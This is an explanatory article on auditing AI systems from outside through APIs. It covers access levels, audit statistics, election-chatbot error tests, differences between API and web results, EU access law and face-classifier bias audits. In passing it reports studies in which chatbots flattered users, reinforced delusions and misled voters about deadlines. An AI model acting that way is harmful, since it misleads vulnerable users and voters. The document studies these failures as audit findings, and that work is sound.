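# Automated external auditing of AI systems through APIs: what can and cannot be automated

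## What an external audit through an API is

An external audit of an AI system is a systematic test of that system against a stated question or standard, done by someone outside the company that runs it. The auditor may be a firm the company hired, a regulator, a newspaper or a university group. Since 2023, for example, New York City has barred employers from using automated hiring tools that have not had a bias audit within the past year. An independent auditor compares how often the tool selects applicants of different sexes and races. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses that law as its running case.

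Many developers keep the workings of their models private, so an outsider usually accesses a model through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets a program send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. A program can send ten thousand queries overnight, but it is less obvious how much of the rest of an audit can be done by programs and other AI models.

### Audits, in-house tests and monitoring

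The word "audit" has loose and strict uses, and work through an API fits the looser sense, which requires only an outside tester and a stated question. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, takes a broad definition from a recent MIT Press book: a rigorous, systematic evaluation of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is stricter. It says that an evaluation measures a property of a model, a verification confirms whether a particular claim is true, and an audit examines evidence to give other people assurance. The kind of audit it recommends for leading developers also needs deep access to non-public information, which a public API does not offer. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) sets three conditions: an independent auditor, a standard to audit against, and attention to the risks of the whole system.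 Most of the self-described audits it reviewed had no independent outside auditor, and it concludes that they were closer to evaluations.

Cen and Alur use "external" only for auditors hired by the organisation they audit, and call all others "third-party". *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses a simpler, wider definition that covers audit firms, researchers, civil-society groups and government bodies.

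A company's own staff can run the same queries as an outsider, usually with far better access, but their findings are less credible. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the conflict of interest: the company that wants to release a model on schedule also decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and its safety team may come under pressure to sign off early. When a product team tests its own product, Diakopoulos prefers to call it "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an audit.

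Monitoring, by contrast, examines what real users send. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for programmers, reports that the company's systems monitor GPT-6 Astra for misalignment (roughly, behaviour at odds with what people intended) and raise alerts. The operator of a deployed system also holds its logs, the instructions in force and the record of every action an AI agent took, all of which *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists as evidence for investigators after an incident. An auditor who can only send queries has none of this, and so cannot tell how often a fault reaches a real user. But the auditor can try inputs that no user has sent yet, which Cen and Alur count as one of the main attractions of the method.

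### What goes into an API call and what comes back

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained medical risk models on the records of a large stroke trial. The input is 25 facts about a patient on entry to the trial, including age, sex, level of consciousness and systolic blood pressure. The output is one number, the log-odds of a bad outcome such as death within six months, which is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of that outcome. About 21.5% of the later patients in the trial died within six months, which corresponds to log-odds of −1.3.

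The study was a *planted-flaw test*, which tries an auditing method on models that have a known fault deliberately built in. One kind of fault lowered the log-odds by 1.0 for a subgroup of patients. For a patient in that subgroup whose risk should be 21.5%, the model would return 9%. No single reply looks wrong, so the fault shows only when somebody compares many replies. A credit-scoring model has the same form, taking in income and debts and returning a score or a decision.

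According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, a request to a chat model names the model and contains a list of messages. One message can be a *system prompt*, which holds standing instructions. For its newer models, OpenAI calls this a developer message and says that the model should follow it whatever the user writes. The user's message contains the question. The request can also set the *temperature*, a number from 0 to 2 that controls how random the choice of words is. The API returns the generated text, the model's name, a time stamp, the reason the text ended and a count of *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes.

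On some models, an auditor can also request *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens. If a model answering a yes-or-no question gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.3, the log-probabilities are −0.51 and −1.20. The auditor gets these from one reply instead of estimating them from dozens of repeated queries. Few commercial endpoints offer this. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) obtained log-probabilities from two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but the other closed endpoints it tried rejected the request or returned nothing usable. For GPT-6 models, OpenAI tells programmers to remove the temperature and log-probability settings whenever the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra has no option to turn reasoning off, so an outside auditor of that model gets text without log-probabilities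 and cannot set how random it is.

Setting the temperature to zero, where a model allows it, does not make replies fully repeatable. One cause is that the provider's servers process requests in batches, and the batching affects the output, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guidance also warns that two providers may serve the same model with materially different abilities, for instance because one stores the model's numbers at lower precision. Strictly speaking, an audit therefore tests an *endpoint*, one model as served by one provider at one API address.

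### Levels of access

With *black-box access*, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. *Grey-box access* adds some internal values, such as log-probabilities. *White-box access* lets the auditor inspect or alter the model's weights (the numbers set in training) and its internal activity. An auditor with any of these may also get documents, code, training data and help from the company's staff, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls "outside-the-box" access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) likewise grades information about a model separately from access to the model itself.

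Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and white-box access to crash-testing it and then inspecting every component.

The definitions of the access levels vary between fields. *AI Forensics* uses "grey-box" for access to logs and system prompts but not to the model's internals. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026), which deals with classifiers, counts the returned class probabilities as black-box and only the raw scores behind them as grey-box. That makes some sense, since the probability is the output that users of a classifier or a risk score receive. For language models, Charnock and colleagues count log-probabilities as grey-box, which is the better usage there. Because the definitions vary, an audit report that describes its access only as "grey-box" leaves readers unsure what the auditor could see.

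### The statistics of a small audit

Suppose a company states that its chat model refuses at most 10% of ordinary medical questions. An auditor draws 100 such questions at random from a large pool, sends each one to the model once, and counts 16 refusals. The auditor must then decide whether this result is enough evidence that the company's claim is false.

Another 100 questions would have given another count. This is *sampling error*. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the count averages 10 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3, so 7 or 13 refusals would surprise nobody. Sixteen is further out. A *hypothesis test* turns "further out" into a rule. The auditor starts from a *null hypothesis*, here that the true rate is 10%, the most the company's claim allows, and works out the *p-value*: the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one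 observed. For 16 or more refusals it is 0.04. An auditor who decided beforehand to report a breach whenever the p-value fell below 0.05 would report one. (The 0.04 is not the probability that the company is telling the truth, though people often read it that way.)

The rule can raise a *false alarm* or miss a real breach. If a model's true refusal rate is exactly 10%, 4% of such audits will still count 16 or more refusals and raise a false alarm. The rule's *power* is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. If the true rate is 20%, the auditor will count at least 16 refusals 87% of the time, but if it is 15%, this will happen only 43% of the time. Sending 400 questions and reporting a breach at 51 or more refusals raises the power at 15% to about 91%. Queries are cheap, which is a large part of the appeal of auditing through an API.

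The presumption an audit starts from determines who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur write the requirement as *g*(*f*) ≤ 0, where *f* is the model and *g* measures how far it exceeds the limit; in the example, *g* is the refusal rate minus 0.10. If the auditor presumes that the company complies, the auditor has to prove a breach, whereas if the auditor presumes that *g*(*f*) > 0, the company needs evidence to clear itself. Had the count been 8 refusals, the auditor would have no breach to report under the first presumption, but the company would not be cleared under the second, because a model that refuses 10% of questions would produce 8 or fewer refusals about a third of the time. Cen and Alur criticize New York's rules for requiring "statistically significant" data without naming the presumption, since a significance test can reject a null hypothesis but never confirm it.

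Automated audits often test many things because programs make it easy, and each added test raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who checks 20 independent properties of a faultless model, using tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

Repeated queries are also not independent evidence. In Liu and Yang's study, an AI model looked for planted faults and found them in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The 95% confidence interval, a range built to contain the true value in 95 cases out of 100, was 80% to 99%. It was this wide because the 72 runs were three runs on each of 24 models, and runs on the same model tend to succeed or fail together. Liu and Yang therefore divided the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per model and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If the three runs always agreed, *ρ* would be 1 and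 the 72 runs would count as 24. The same correction applies when an auditor sends a chat model the same question three times.

### The tasks of an audit

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, divides evaluation into three stages: defining objectives, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. An audit through an API can be divided into smaller steps.

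1. **Set the question.** Someone decides which property matters and what counts as a breach.
2. **Obtain access.** The auditor buys an ordinary account, comes to an agreement with the company or relies on a legal right. NIST (2025) runs tests on applications to which it has received API access.
3. **Choose queries.** These may be a fixed list, a random sample, or a sequence in which each query depends on earlier replies.
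4. **Send them.** A program does this, and records the model version, the provider and all the settings. Without those records, the International Network warns, the logs may later be impossible to interpret.
5. **Score the replies.** A risk score is already a number. Free text needs a person, a fixed rule or a *judge model*, an AI model that scores replies against a written rubric.
6. **Test the result,** with the statistics above.
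7. **Repeat,** since the company may change the model behind the endpoint.
8. **Interpret.** Does a refusal rate of 16% harm anyone, and would it show up in the product that patients use? The International Network leaves interpretation out of the scope of its guidance.
9. **Report** to the company, the regulator or the public.

### Three senses of "automated"

The International Network calls an evaluation "automated" when no person judges whether individual answers are correct. This definition covers only scoring, not the other eight tasks. The word has at least three senses in wider use, and people often switch between them when making claims about automated auditing.

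In *scripted* automation, a program repeats what a person specified. Liu and Yang wrote a script that searched each model for subgroups with oddly low or high scores, known risk factors whose effect was reversed, and sudden jumps in the score. It found all 24 planted faults, but Liu and Yang knew which three kinds of fault to look for and had supplied the list of risk factors.

In *delegated* automation, an AI model makes choices within a brief set by a person. An *auditor agent* is a model that plans queries, sends them to the model under audit (the *target model*) and reports what it finds. Liu and Yang used GPT-6 Astra as the auditor agent. In their prompt, they described the inputs and asked for an explanation of the target model and a list of its problems, but did not mention planted faults or suggest how to search. The agent wrote its own code and chose its own queries. A typical run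 took 16 minutes.

In *unattended* automation, nobody is involved at all. The term "fully automated" suggests this kind, and the other two are easily mistaken for it. Companies' internal auditors use "continuous audit" to mean checks that run automatically all the time, but *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that such checks need sustained engineering maintenance and specialist skills that audit teams often lack. Liu and Yang's agent worked alone once a run began, and a program did all the judging, but the two researchers had reviewed the whole set-up before the first run and amended seven points. One amendment fixed a leak in which the error message from a failed call exposed the layer of code that added the planted fault.

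## Setting the question and choosing the interface

Few audits begin with a question that a program could answer. Someone may want to know whether a chatbot is "reliable on voting", which leaves open which questions matter, what counts as a mistake and how many mistakes are too many. Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, faced these choices before the November 2026 midterm elections, when it commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to test seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two features of Google Search. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported interim results in late October, when the firm had collected 151,872 answers.

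### From a vague question to a measurable one

An auditor needs a *population* of queries, the whole set of questions that the result is supposed to describe. Dewey Digital took its prompts from Google's autocomplete suggestions, kept the exact wording and covered every candidate in 63 close races. A program can do nearly all of this, and using autocomplete suggestions keeps researchers from inventing questions that no voter would ask. But the method introduces a bias, because people type a few words into a search box but may tell a chatbot that they moved in August or have an old conviction. Voting rules also differ between states and often between counties, and they change from one election to the next, as ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out. Somebody therefore has to compile the correct answers for each place and keep them up to date.

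The auditor also decides how much weight to give each query. Suppose 95% of voters' questions concern ordinary deadlines, where a chatbot errs 4% of the time, and 5% concern voting after a felony conviction, where it errs 40% of the time. The overall error rate, found by multiplying each topic's error rate by its weight and adding the results, is 5.8% if the weights follow the traffic and 22% if the two topics count equally. Weighting by traffic shows how the chatbot does on the typical question, while equal weighting is more likely to reveal that it fails a small group badly. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, an account of a 2024 test, mentions one such failure, an answer wrongly implying that people with felonies in Nevada must go through a process to regain the vote.

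The auditor then has to define an error. The nonprofit published two rates for questions on voting logistics in October. It found that 13.9% of answers were inaccurate or outdated on a stated fact, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Factual errors are easier to check against an official website, while misleading answers are closer to what people worry about but require somebody to imagine what a voter would do after reading them.

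Other election tests have defined failure differently. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that four chatbots failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources in 90% of their election answers, though only about 36% of the answers contained a factual error. Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026) describes a study that counted incomplete answers as well as outdated ones, and found that nearly a third fell short. One reason to count small faults is that many partly correct answers could together frustrate voters into giving up, as AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), the report of the earlier test, warns. But a wide definition also lets an auditor reach an alarming failure rate by counting omissions that would never keep anyone from voting.

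The auditor also needs a rule for counting refusals. If a chatbot declines 20 of 100 questions, answers 72 correctly and gets 8 wrong, its error rate is 8% of all questions or 10% of those it answered, and 28% of the questions go without a correct answer. A company could lower the 8% figure by making the chatbot refuse more often, which would leave more voters without an answer. In the nonprofit's test, voting questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An auditor who counted only wrong statements would miss that difference.

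The data cannot determine an acceptable error rate either. Gardner takes the strict view that AI systems that cannot get simple facts straight "should not be in the business of providing them". A more lenient auditor might ask what the voter would have done otherwise. Using a chatbot that misleads 6% of the time may be better than asking a neighbour, but it is probably not better than calling the county election office. Comparing chatbots is easier because an auditor can give them all the same prompts. Gardner reports that about a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. These figures rank the three chatbots but do not establish that an error rate of a tenth is acceptable.

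A measurable version of the original question might read as follows:

> In the first week of October, the chatbot's free web version receives voting-logistics questions drawn at random from autocomplete suggestions in ten named states, with each state weighted equally. Do more than 2% of its answers contain a statement that could keep an eligible voter from voting or from having their vote counted, judged against the state election office's website on the same day?

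A program can draw those questions, send them and compute the share. It can also recompute the share under several definitions of error with little extra computation, which is a good reason to publish more than one. But other choices are value judgements: whose questions to include, how to weight them, which mistakes matter, whether a failure to answer counts as an error, and where to set the limit. A language model can propose an answer to each, but a person still has to adopt that answer and defend it to the company and to voters. It is safer to adopt the answers before the first query, because an auditor who chooses the definition of error afterwards can choose the one that gives the result they want.

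### Why the API may not be the product

The measurable question specifies the free web version, and Anthropic disputed the October test's choice of interface. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that part of the test used the developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

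Anthropic's objection is of a plausible kind, because a chatbot product surrounds the model with other layers. The user's account and subscription may determine which version of the model replies. The company adds a hidden system prompt, and perhaps the user's saved instructions and memories of earlier chats. The model may search the web before it answers, and a filter may then alter or block the answer. An API request skips some of these layers and leaves others for the programmer to supply.

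Election safeguards often belong to those layers. According to Proof News, in 2024 Anthropic announced a trial in which election questions to its chatbot would trigger a pop-up pointing to TurboVote, a site run by the nonprofit Democracy Works. On October 20, 2026, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that Democracy Works' data on deadlines and polling places was available in ChatGPT across the United States. An auditor who queried the underlying models through an API would probably have seen neither the pop-up nor the data. The sampling date also matters, because a sample of ChatGPT answers from that October could mix answers from before and after the change.

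Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) made the most careful measurement of the gap between API and web results in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They sent identical questions, within seconds of each other, to the API and web versions of seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They turned off memory and, where they could, web search. They also opened a new chat for every question and repeated everything five times. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points lower on the web (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6 points). Repeated answers also agreed less often on the web.

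Individual results varied widely around that average. On a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% on the web. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.3 Instant did better on the web. The systems' rankings also differed between the API and the web, with an average correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. An API test may therefore be an unreliable way to choose between two similar chatbots.

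Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the product by adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' system prompts, but the average size of the gap only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. These figures are larger than 3.4 because differences in opposite directions no longer cancel out, and they cover only five of the systems. Changing the randomness settings had no measurable effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning made a difference in one of the tests. The cause therefore remains unknown. The web versions may even have run slightly different models, which an outsider cannot check.

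This helps only a little with the election dispute. On a benchmark of factual knowledge, the three Claude models did 2.5 to 5.7 points worse on the web, whereas Anthropic's objection requires Claude to do better there. Those gaps are also small beside the roughly 23 points between Claude and ChatGPT in the October test. But answers about this year's deadlines depend heavily on web search, which Wang and colleagues had switched off, and the benchmark would not have triggered any election safeguard. The nonprofit's comparison on the web is more relevant evidence than any benchmark. Paired results for Claude on each question would largely settle the matter, since "comparable" could cover a difference of several points.

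An auditor also cannot correct for the gap between the API and the product by subtracting a fixed amount, because the gap changes direction. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the chat product. ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the product. OpenAI's documentation described both API endpoints as meant for evaluating how the models behave in ChatGPT, so an auditor had good reason to trust them.

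*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found three of four models more sycophantic (inclined to flatter or side with the user) in the product than through the API. DeepSeek was the exception, and its rate on one measure was 82.3% through the API and 43.0% in the product. A gap can also appear without notice. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored about 75 through the API and 72 on the web, but in a later round the API score was still 75 while the web version was returning zeros.

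Some properties carry over between interfaces better than others. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to two GPT models, three times each through ChatGPT and the API. The medical content was fairly stable, since two replies from different interfaces shared only slightly fewer clinical concepts than two from the same one. The manner of the replies depended more on the interface. GPT-5.3 asked the patient for more information in 76% of ChatGPT replies and 54% of API replies, while GPT-5.4 did so less often in ChatGPT (52%) than through the API (77%). The cited web pages varied too. Two GPT-5.4 replies from the same interface shared about 17% of their pages, and two from different interfaces shared 11%. Findings about factual errors may therefore transfer between interfaces better than findings about tone, at least when both interfaces can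 search the web.

For some questions, the API is the right interface to test. A county that builds a voter-help assistant on Claude would normally use the API, without any safeguards Anthropic adds to its own app. An error rate measured through the API is more relevant to those voters than one measured in the app, because it reflects the absence of those safeguards.

### API queries, browser automation and donated chats

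Querying the API is the cheapest and fastest method. APIs are built for programs, so an auditor who sends ordinary questions at a normal rate is unlikely to be banned. However, the results may not apply to the product.

*Browser automation* uses a program to open the chatbot's web page, type each question and copy the reply. It captures the product itself, at least for a new account with no history. However, it is slow, and a change to the page can easily break it. Wang and colleagues used 11 paid accounts and sent at most 150 queries every three hours to respect rate limits and avoid setting off bot detection. Whenever they hit a limit, they waited two hours. At that pace, ten thousand queries take more than eight days. They also cut six of their benchmarks from 28,659 questions to 858 to make repeated runs feasible. Kirgis and colleagues instead had research assistants paste each turn into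 ChatGPT by hand, which limits a study to dozens of conversations.

A fresh account still differs from a typical user's account. States United's *AI and Elections* tried to better approximate real users by querying Google's AI both in a private browser session and from an account with a history of browsing sceptical of elections. Testing the product itself can also reveal rules that no API setting would show. Pu and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, a health feature inside ChatGPT, would not activate for eight of their 50 questions, and all eight concerned somebody else's health.

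Real users can also donate copies of their own chats. These have the highest fidelity because they reflect the memory, location and account settings that applied, and exporting them is unlikely to get anyone blocked. But volunteers may differ from other users, their chats may contain private details that someone must remove, and the auditor cannot choose the questions. If only three donors asked about absentee ballots, the auditor has only three answers to study. A hybrid approach is to recruit users to ask set questions from their own accounts. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that compared real users' ChatGPT and Gemini sessions with bare model calls and found that identical prompts could produce different responses because of personalisation.

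An auditor on a small budget can estimate the product's error rate by sending every question through the API and a random subset through the product on the same day. If the API errs on 14% of 10,000 questions, and the product errs 3 percentage points more often than the API on the 500 questions sent to both, the estimate for the product is 17%. Most of the uncertainty in that estimate comes from the 500 pairs. The method saves work only if the two interfaces tend to fail on the same questions.

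### Who may query

Anyone who can open an account can query a commercial chatbot, but on the company's terms. Wang and colleagues warn that those terms may restrict browser automation even for research, and that anyone repeating their study may face legal or practical barriers. A US federal district court held in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that breaking a website's terms to test it for discrimination is not in itself a crime under the main computer-crime law, but a company can still close the account. The risk also depends on the subject, since a test of whether a model will help with a cyberattack looks much like an attempted cyberattack, while questions about polling places look like ordinary use.

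Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that AI companies make two commitments to good-faith researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over safety research that follows agreed rules on disclosing faults. Under a technical safe harbour, it would protect the researchers' accounts from suspension. Both are voluntary, and neither would make the API behave more like the product. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require developers of consumer health AI to offer researchers an API that reproduces what consumers get.

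The European Commission has the strongest legal power. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose AI models, and has applied since 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 92*). An evaluation must either assess whether a provider complies with the Act or investigate systemic risks (European Commission, summary of *Article 92*). The Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or by further technical means, including source code.

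*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which entered into force on 10 August, says the Commission may ask for access to a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during use, up to everything the provider's own employees can access. The Commission can set minimum speeds so that a provider cannot comply by offering an API that is too slow for the evaluation. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the Commission's access, which makes it harder for the company to learn what the evaluators are testing. When it chooses experts, the Commission must consider shared ownership and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months.

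A nonprofit or newspaper that wants to run its own audit does not have these powers. Article 92 also concerns models, and a bare model may answer differently from the chatbot built on it. The article's list of access types looks broad enough to reduce this problem, but the Commission would have to specify the access it needs in its decision.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives outsiders different rights. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 makes them pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Article 40 lets researchers vetted by a national regulator obtain internal data to study systemic risks, and gives a wider group of researchers access to data that is already public on the service. Google Search was designated in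 2023, so its yearly audits can cover the AI summaries among its results. But a chatbot's reply to one user is not public data, and neither article gives researchers the right to send thousands of test questions. Wang and colleagues also point to audits of social media platforms in which the data that companies supplied to researchers did not always match what users saw.

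## Measuring a stated property

Once the auditor has fixed the property, the population of queries and the interface, a program can do nearly all the measuring. It draws *n* inputs at random from a stored pool, sends each one to the endpoint, compares the reply with a stored correct answer and counts the mistakes. If 100 replies in 1,000 are wrong, the estimated error rate *p* is 10%, and the usual 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 8.1% to 11.9%. To measure the gap between two groups, the program subtracts one error rate from the other and adds the two variances under the square root. With 1,000 queries per group and error rates of 10% and 15%, the gap is 5 percentage points, plus or minus 2.9.

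That interval accounts only for sampling error. If a face classifier errs mostly on dim photographs and the pool contains only studio portraits, a million queries will give a precise but wrong answer. *P2NIA* (2025) shows mathematically that when the auditor's inputs differ from the population a platform serves, the estimate of a fairness gap can be off by an amount proportional to the distance between the two. More queries do not reduce that error, so most of the human work goes into preparing what the program loads before it starts: the pool, the correct answers and, for a comparison of groups, a group label for each input.

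### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, ran this loop on three commercial APIs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Each took a photograph of a face and returned "male" or "female". Existing test sets were a poor fit, since lighter-skinned people made up 80% of one and 86% of another. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and queried the APIs in April and May 2017. The share of faces that each one misclassified was as follows:

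| Classifier | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The overall figures don't show most of this. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but between 61% and 72% of the errors. Photographic quality might have explained this, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore checked the South African portraits separately, since those varied in skin type but were consistent in quality, and found much the same pattern. All of Microsoft's errors on the South African portraits were on darker-skinned women.

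*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. This suggests that publicity helped, but Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier scores for those two companies. The three named companies also knew which test they had failed, and the faces were available to download, so some of the improvement may be specific to those faces. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024), a later audit that used photographs of cricketers, found that gaps between men and women remained. For players from richer countries, the gaps ranged from nearly 3 points for Microsoft to nearly 10 for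 Face++.

Microsoft has since stopped letting customers use its face API to infer gender. It announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that the feature was closed to new customers from June 2022 and that existing customers had to stop using it by June 2023. The company cited the risk of stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services, which a lower error rate would not have removed.

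### Where the correct answers come from

Three annotators labelled the parliamentarians' gender from their names, titles such as "Ms" and appearance in photographs, and a dermatologist made the final decision on their skin types, using a six-point scale. For other properties, the correct answers may come from an official record (a registration deadline), the way the auditor built the question (a sum with a known total) or a later event (whether a patient died within six months). A program can look up all of these answers once somebody has assembled them. If the system replies in free text, the auditor also needs a way to decide whether the reply matches the correct answer.

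Sometimes the correct answer exists but nobody can observe it. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it turned down would have. Similarly, an employer doesn't learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job. An auditor can then measure errors only among accepted people, or use a substitute for the correct answer, such as a recruiter's opinion, which may contain the bias under investigation.

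In other cases there is no correct answer among the possible outputs. The companies did not document whether their classifiers were meant to detect sex or gender identity, and for a non-binary person both available labels are wrong, as *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) points out. Audits of gender and skin tone now also cover image generators, as in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). If someone asks for a picture of "a person", no particular gender is correct. The auditor can count how often women appear in a thousand pictures, but has to choose a share to compare the count with, such as half or the share in the local population.

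### Measures of a gap between groups

Let *Ŷ* = 1 mean that the model selects a person, *Y* = 1 that the person is in fact qualified, and *A* = 0 or 1 which of two groups the person belongs to. *Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates:

*P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1) = *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0)

The auditor reports the difference between the two sides. This measure needs group labels but no correct answers, so it is available even when nobody knows who was qualified. *Equalized odds* requires equal error rates:

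*P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = 1) = *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = 0), for both *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

This compares how often the model selects qualified people in each group when *y* = 1, and unqualified people when *y* = 0. The first comparison alone is called *equal opportunity*.

Equal selection rates and equal error rates can conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified. A perfect model selects exactly those people, so its error rate is zero for both groups, but its selection rates differ by 20 percentage points. To select 50 of each, it would have to reject 10 qualified men and accept 10 unqualified women. Whenever different shares of the two groups are qualified, only a model whose decisions are unrelated to qualification can meet both requirements. A program can compute both gaps, but a person has to decide which one counts as unfair and whether "qualified" was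 a fair label.

### Paired queries

Neither measure explains why two groups fare differently. A *paired query* tests whether an attribute affects the decision by sending the same input twice with only that attribute changed, such as a CV under a man's first name and then under a woman's. Pairing also gives a more precise estimate, because the differences between CVs cancel out. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 CVs both ways and the decision changes for 60 of them, with the tool selecting only the man's version in 45 cases and only the woman's in 15. The gap is 3 points, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. If the auditor had instead sent 1,000 CVs with men's names and a different 1,000 with women's, and the tool had selected 30% and 27%, the gap would still be 3 points, but the margin of error would be 4.0 points, too wide to rule out equal treatment.

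The weakness of the method is that a name may suggest age, ethnicity, religion or social class as well as sex, so a model that prefers Jayden to Ethel may be reacting to age. Using many names for each group helps, as does asking people beforehand what each name suggests to them. Changing an explicit label can produce an unusual CV, such as one that describes a man as captain of a women's hockey team, and the model may react to the oddity. Visible traits are no easier to isolate. Buolamwini and Gebru caution that darker skin may be correlated with facial geometry or with styles of presenting gender that were rare in the classifiers' training data.

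A paired query can also change too little. A tool that marks down career breaks will treat both versions of a CV alike and may still reject more women, because more women have career breaks. An auditor who finds no effect of names has therefore not shown that the tool selects men and women at similar rates.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a hiring audit in which each stage, from preparing the data to producing the figures, runs from a single command. It still recommends that a person review every flagged decision, because acting automatically on a false alarm could harm the candidates the audit is supposed to protect.

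### How many queries are enough

For two separate groups with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard formula for the number of queries per group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For error rates of 10% and 15%, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175, the squared difference is 0.0025, and *n* is 683. For 10% and 12.5%, *n* is about 2,500, so halving the gap roughly quadruples *n*.

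Large gaps can be detected with few queries. By the formula, an auditor needs only 16 faces per group to detect the difference between IBM's error rates of 34.7% on darker-skinned women and 0.3% on lighter-skinned men, although the formula is a rough guide for samples that small. Comparing many groups takes more queries. Seven categories of race and ethnicity, each split by sex, make 14 groups, which at 683 queries per group requires 9,562 queries. An API can handle that easily, but collecting 9,562 suitable CVs or photographs with reliable group labels may take months.

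Differences between groups are harder to measure in accurate models because they make few errors. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) tested commercial systems at matching faces to identities. The Amazon and Face++ systems were right more than 97.3% of the time, which left too few errors for any statistically significant finding about groups. This does not show that the systems work equally well for every group.

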